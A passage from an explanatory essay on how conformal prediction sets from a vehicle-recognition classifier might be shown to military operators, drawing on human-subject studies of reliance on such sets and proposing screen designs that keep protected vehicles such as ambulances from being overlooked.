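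Participants in the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues also got faster feedback than an operator may get. They saw the right answer after every trial, which let them learn how far to trust the sets. In the three tasks, they chose from the conformal sets 95, 92 and 99 per cent of the time, close to the stated coverage of 94, 92 and 98 per cent. An operator may learn a vehicle's identity days later or never, and would have less chance to adjust their trust.

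The participants' time pressure also differed from an operator's. Showing a photograph for only 0.22 seconds makes it harder to see, but participants could take as long as they wanted to answer. An operator may have a clear image and only seconds to decide, perhaps while tired or under fire. A short prediction set could help by narrowing the options, or the operator could just take the first label.

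Zhang and colleagues found signs of heavy reliance even without such pressure. On the altered photographs, 48 per cent of people with conformal sets took all their answers from the sets, compared with 25 per cent of people with ten labels and 3 per cent of people with one. This was reasonable in their experiment because the sets nearly always contained the right label, but it would be dangerous after a shift that made short sets omit it.

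Some evidence comes from medical professionals. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues (2021) of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. Clinicians interviewed in another study, which Hullman and colleagues cite, described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. An operator could similarly check a set for protected vehicles first.

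None of these studies involved an opponent trying to fool the system or a decision to use force. A patient has no reason to imitate a different disease, and a doctor can often order another test. A volunteer who mislabels a photograph loses only a few pence.

### What the screen should show

The order of the labels can help or mislead. Cresswell and colleagues did not show people the ranking, and people often picked a wrong label. The classifier's first choice would have been right more often, so a ranked list might have helped them. But when a recogniser is confidently wrong, ranking puts the wrong label where people look first. An engineer could instead list protected classes at the top whenever they are in the set, so that operators don't overlook them. The engineer would have to mark that order clearly, or operators might read it as a ranking by likelihood.

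Showing scores beside the labels has a similar risk. Some participants who trusted the predictions told Zhang and colleagues that they did so more when the score was high, for example above 50 per cent. Engineers should therefore check scores against outcomes, under conditions like those in which the system will be used, before a screen shows them as probabilities.

A general message such as "95 per cent coverage" is a poor description of a single-label set. It would be more useful to show the operator how often single-label sets for that class were wrong in recent labelled cases. This figure would still be an average from earlier conditions, but it would be closer to what the operator needs to know.

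Grouping classes can shorten a long list. If a set contains three models of tank and a tracked personnel carrier, the screen could show "tracked vehicle". This cannot lower coverage if the group includes every label in the set. But "wheeled vehicle" could include military trucks, buses and ambulances, which would hide whether the object is a lawful target or protected. Groups should therefore never mix the two.

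Groups may also affect how people reason about labels that are not shown. Hullman and colleagues suggest that people may find a label outside the set more plausible if it resembles one inside it. This could explain why, in the photograph experiment, wrong answers on the hardest images were closer to the correct label when the sets were larger. A close answer is useful when labelling animals, but an ambulance and a military van may be close in a hierarchy of vehicles and still have completely different legal status.

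A set that includes every class should probably appear as "not identified" instead of as a list. An operator who sees a list of four names may be tempted to choose one, although the recogniser has ruled nothing out. The names can remain available to anyone who wants to examine the image further.

An empty set needs a different message, such as "no listed class fits". The object may be of an unlisted type, or the image may be unclear. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from every label when the set was empty, which suits a test where the correct label for each photograph is on the list. In targeting, that would encourage people to guess when the correct label may not be on the list. Filling the empty set with the highest-scoring label would replace a possible warning with what looks like a firm identification.
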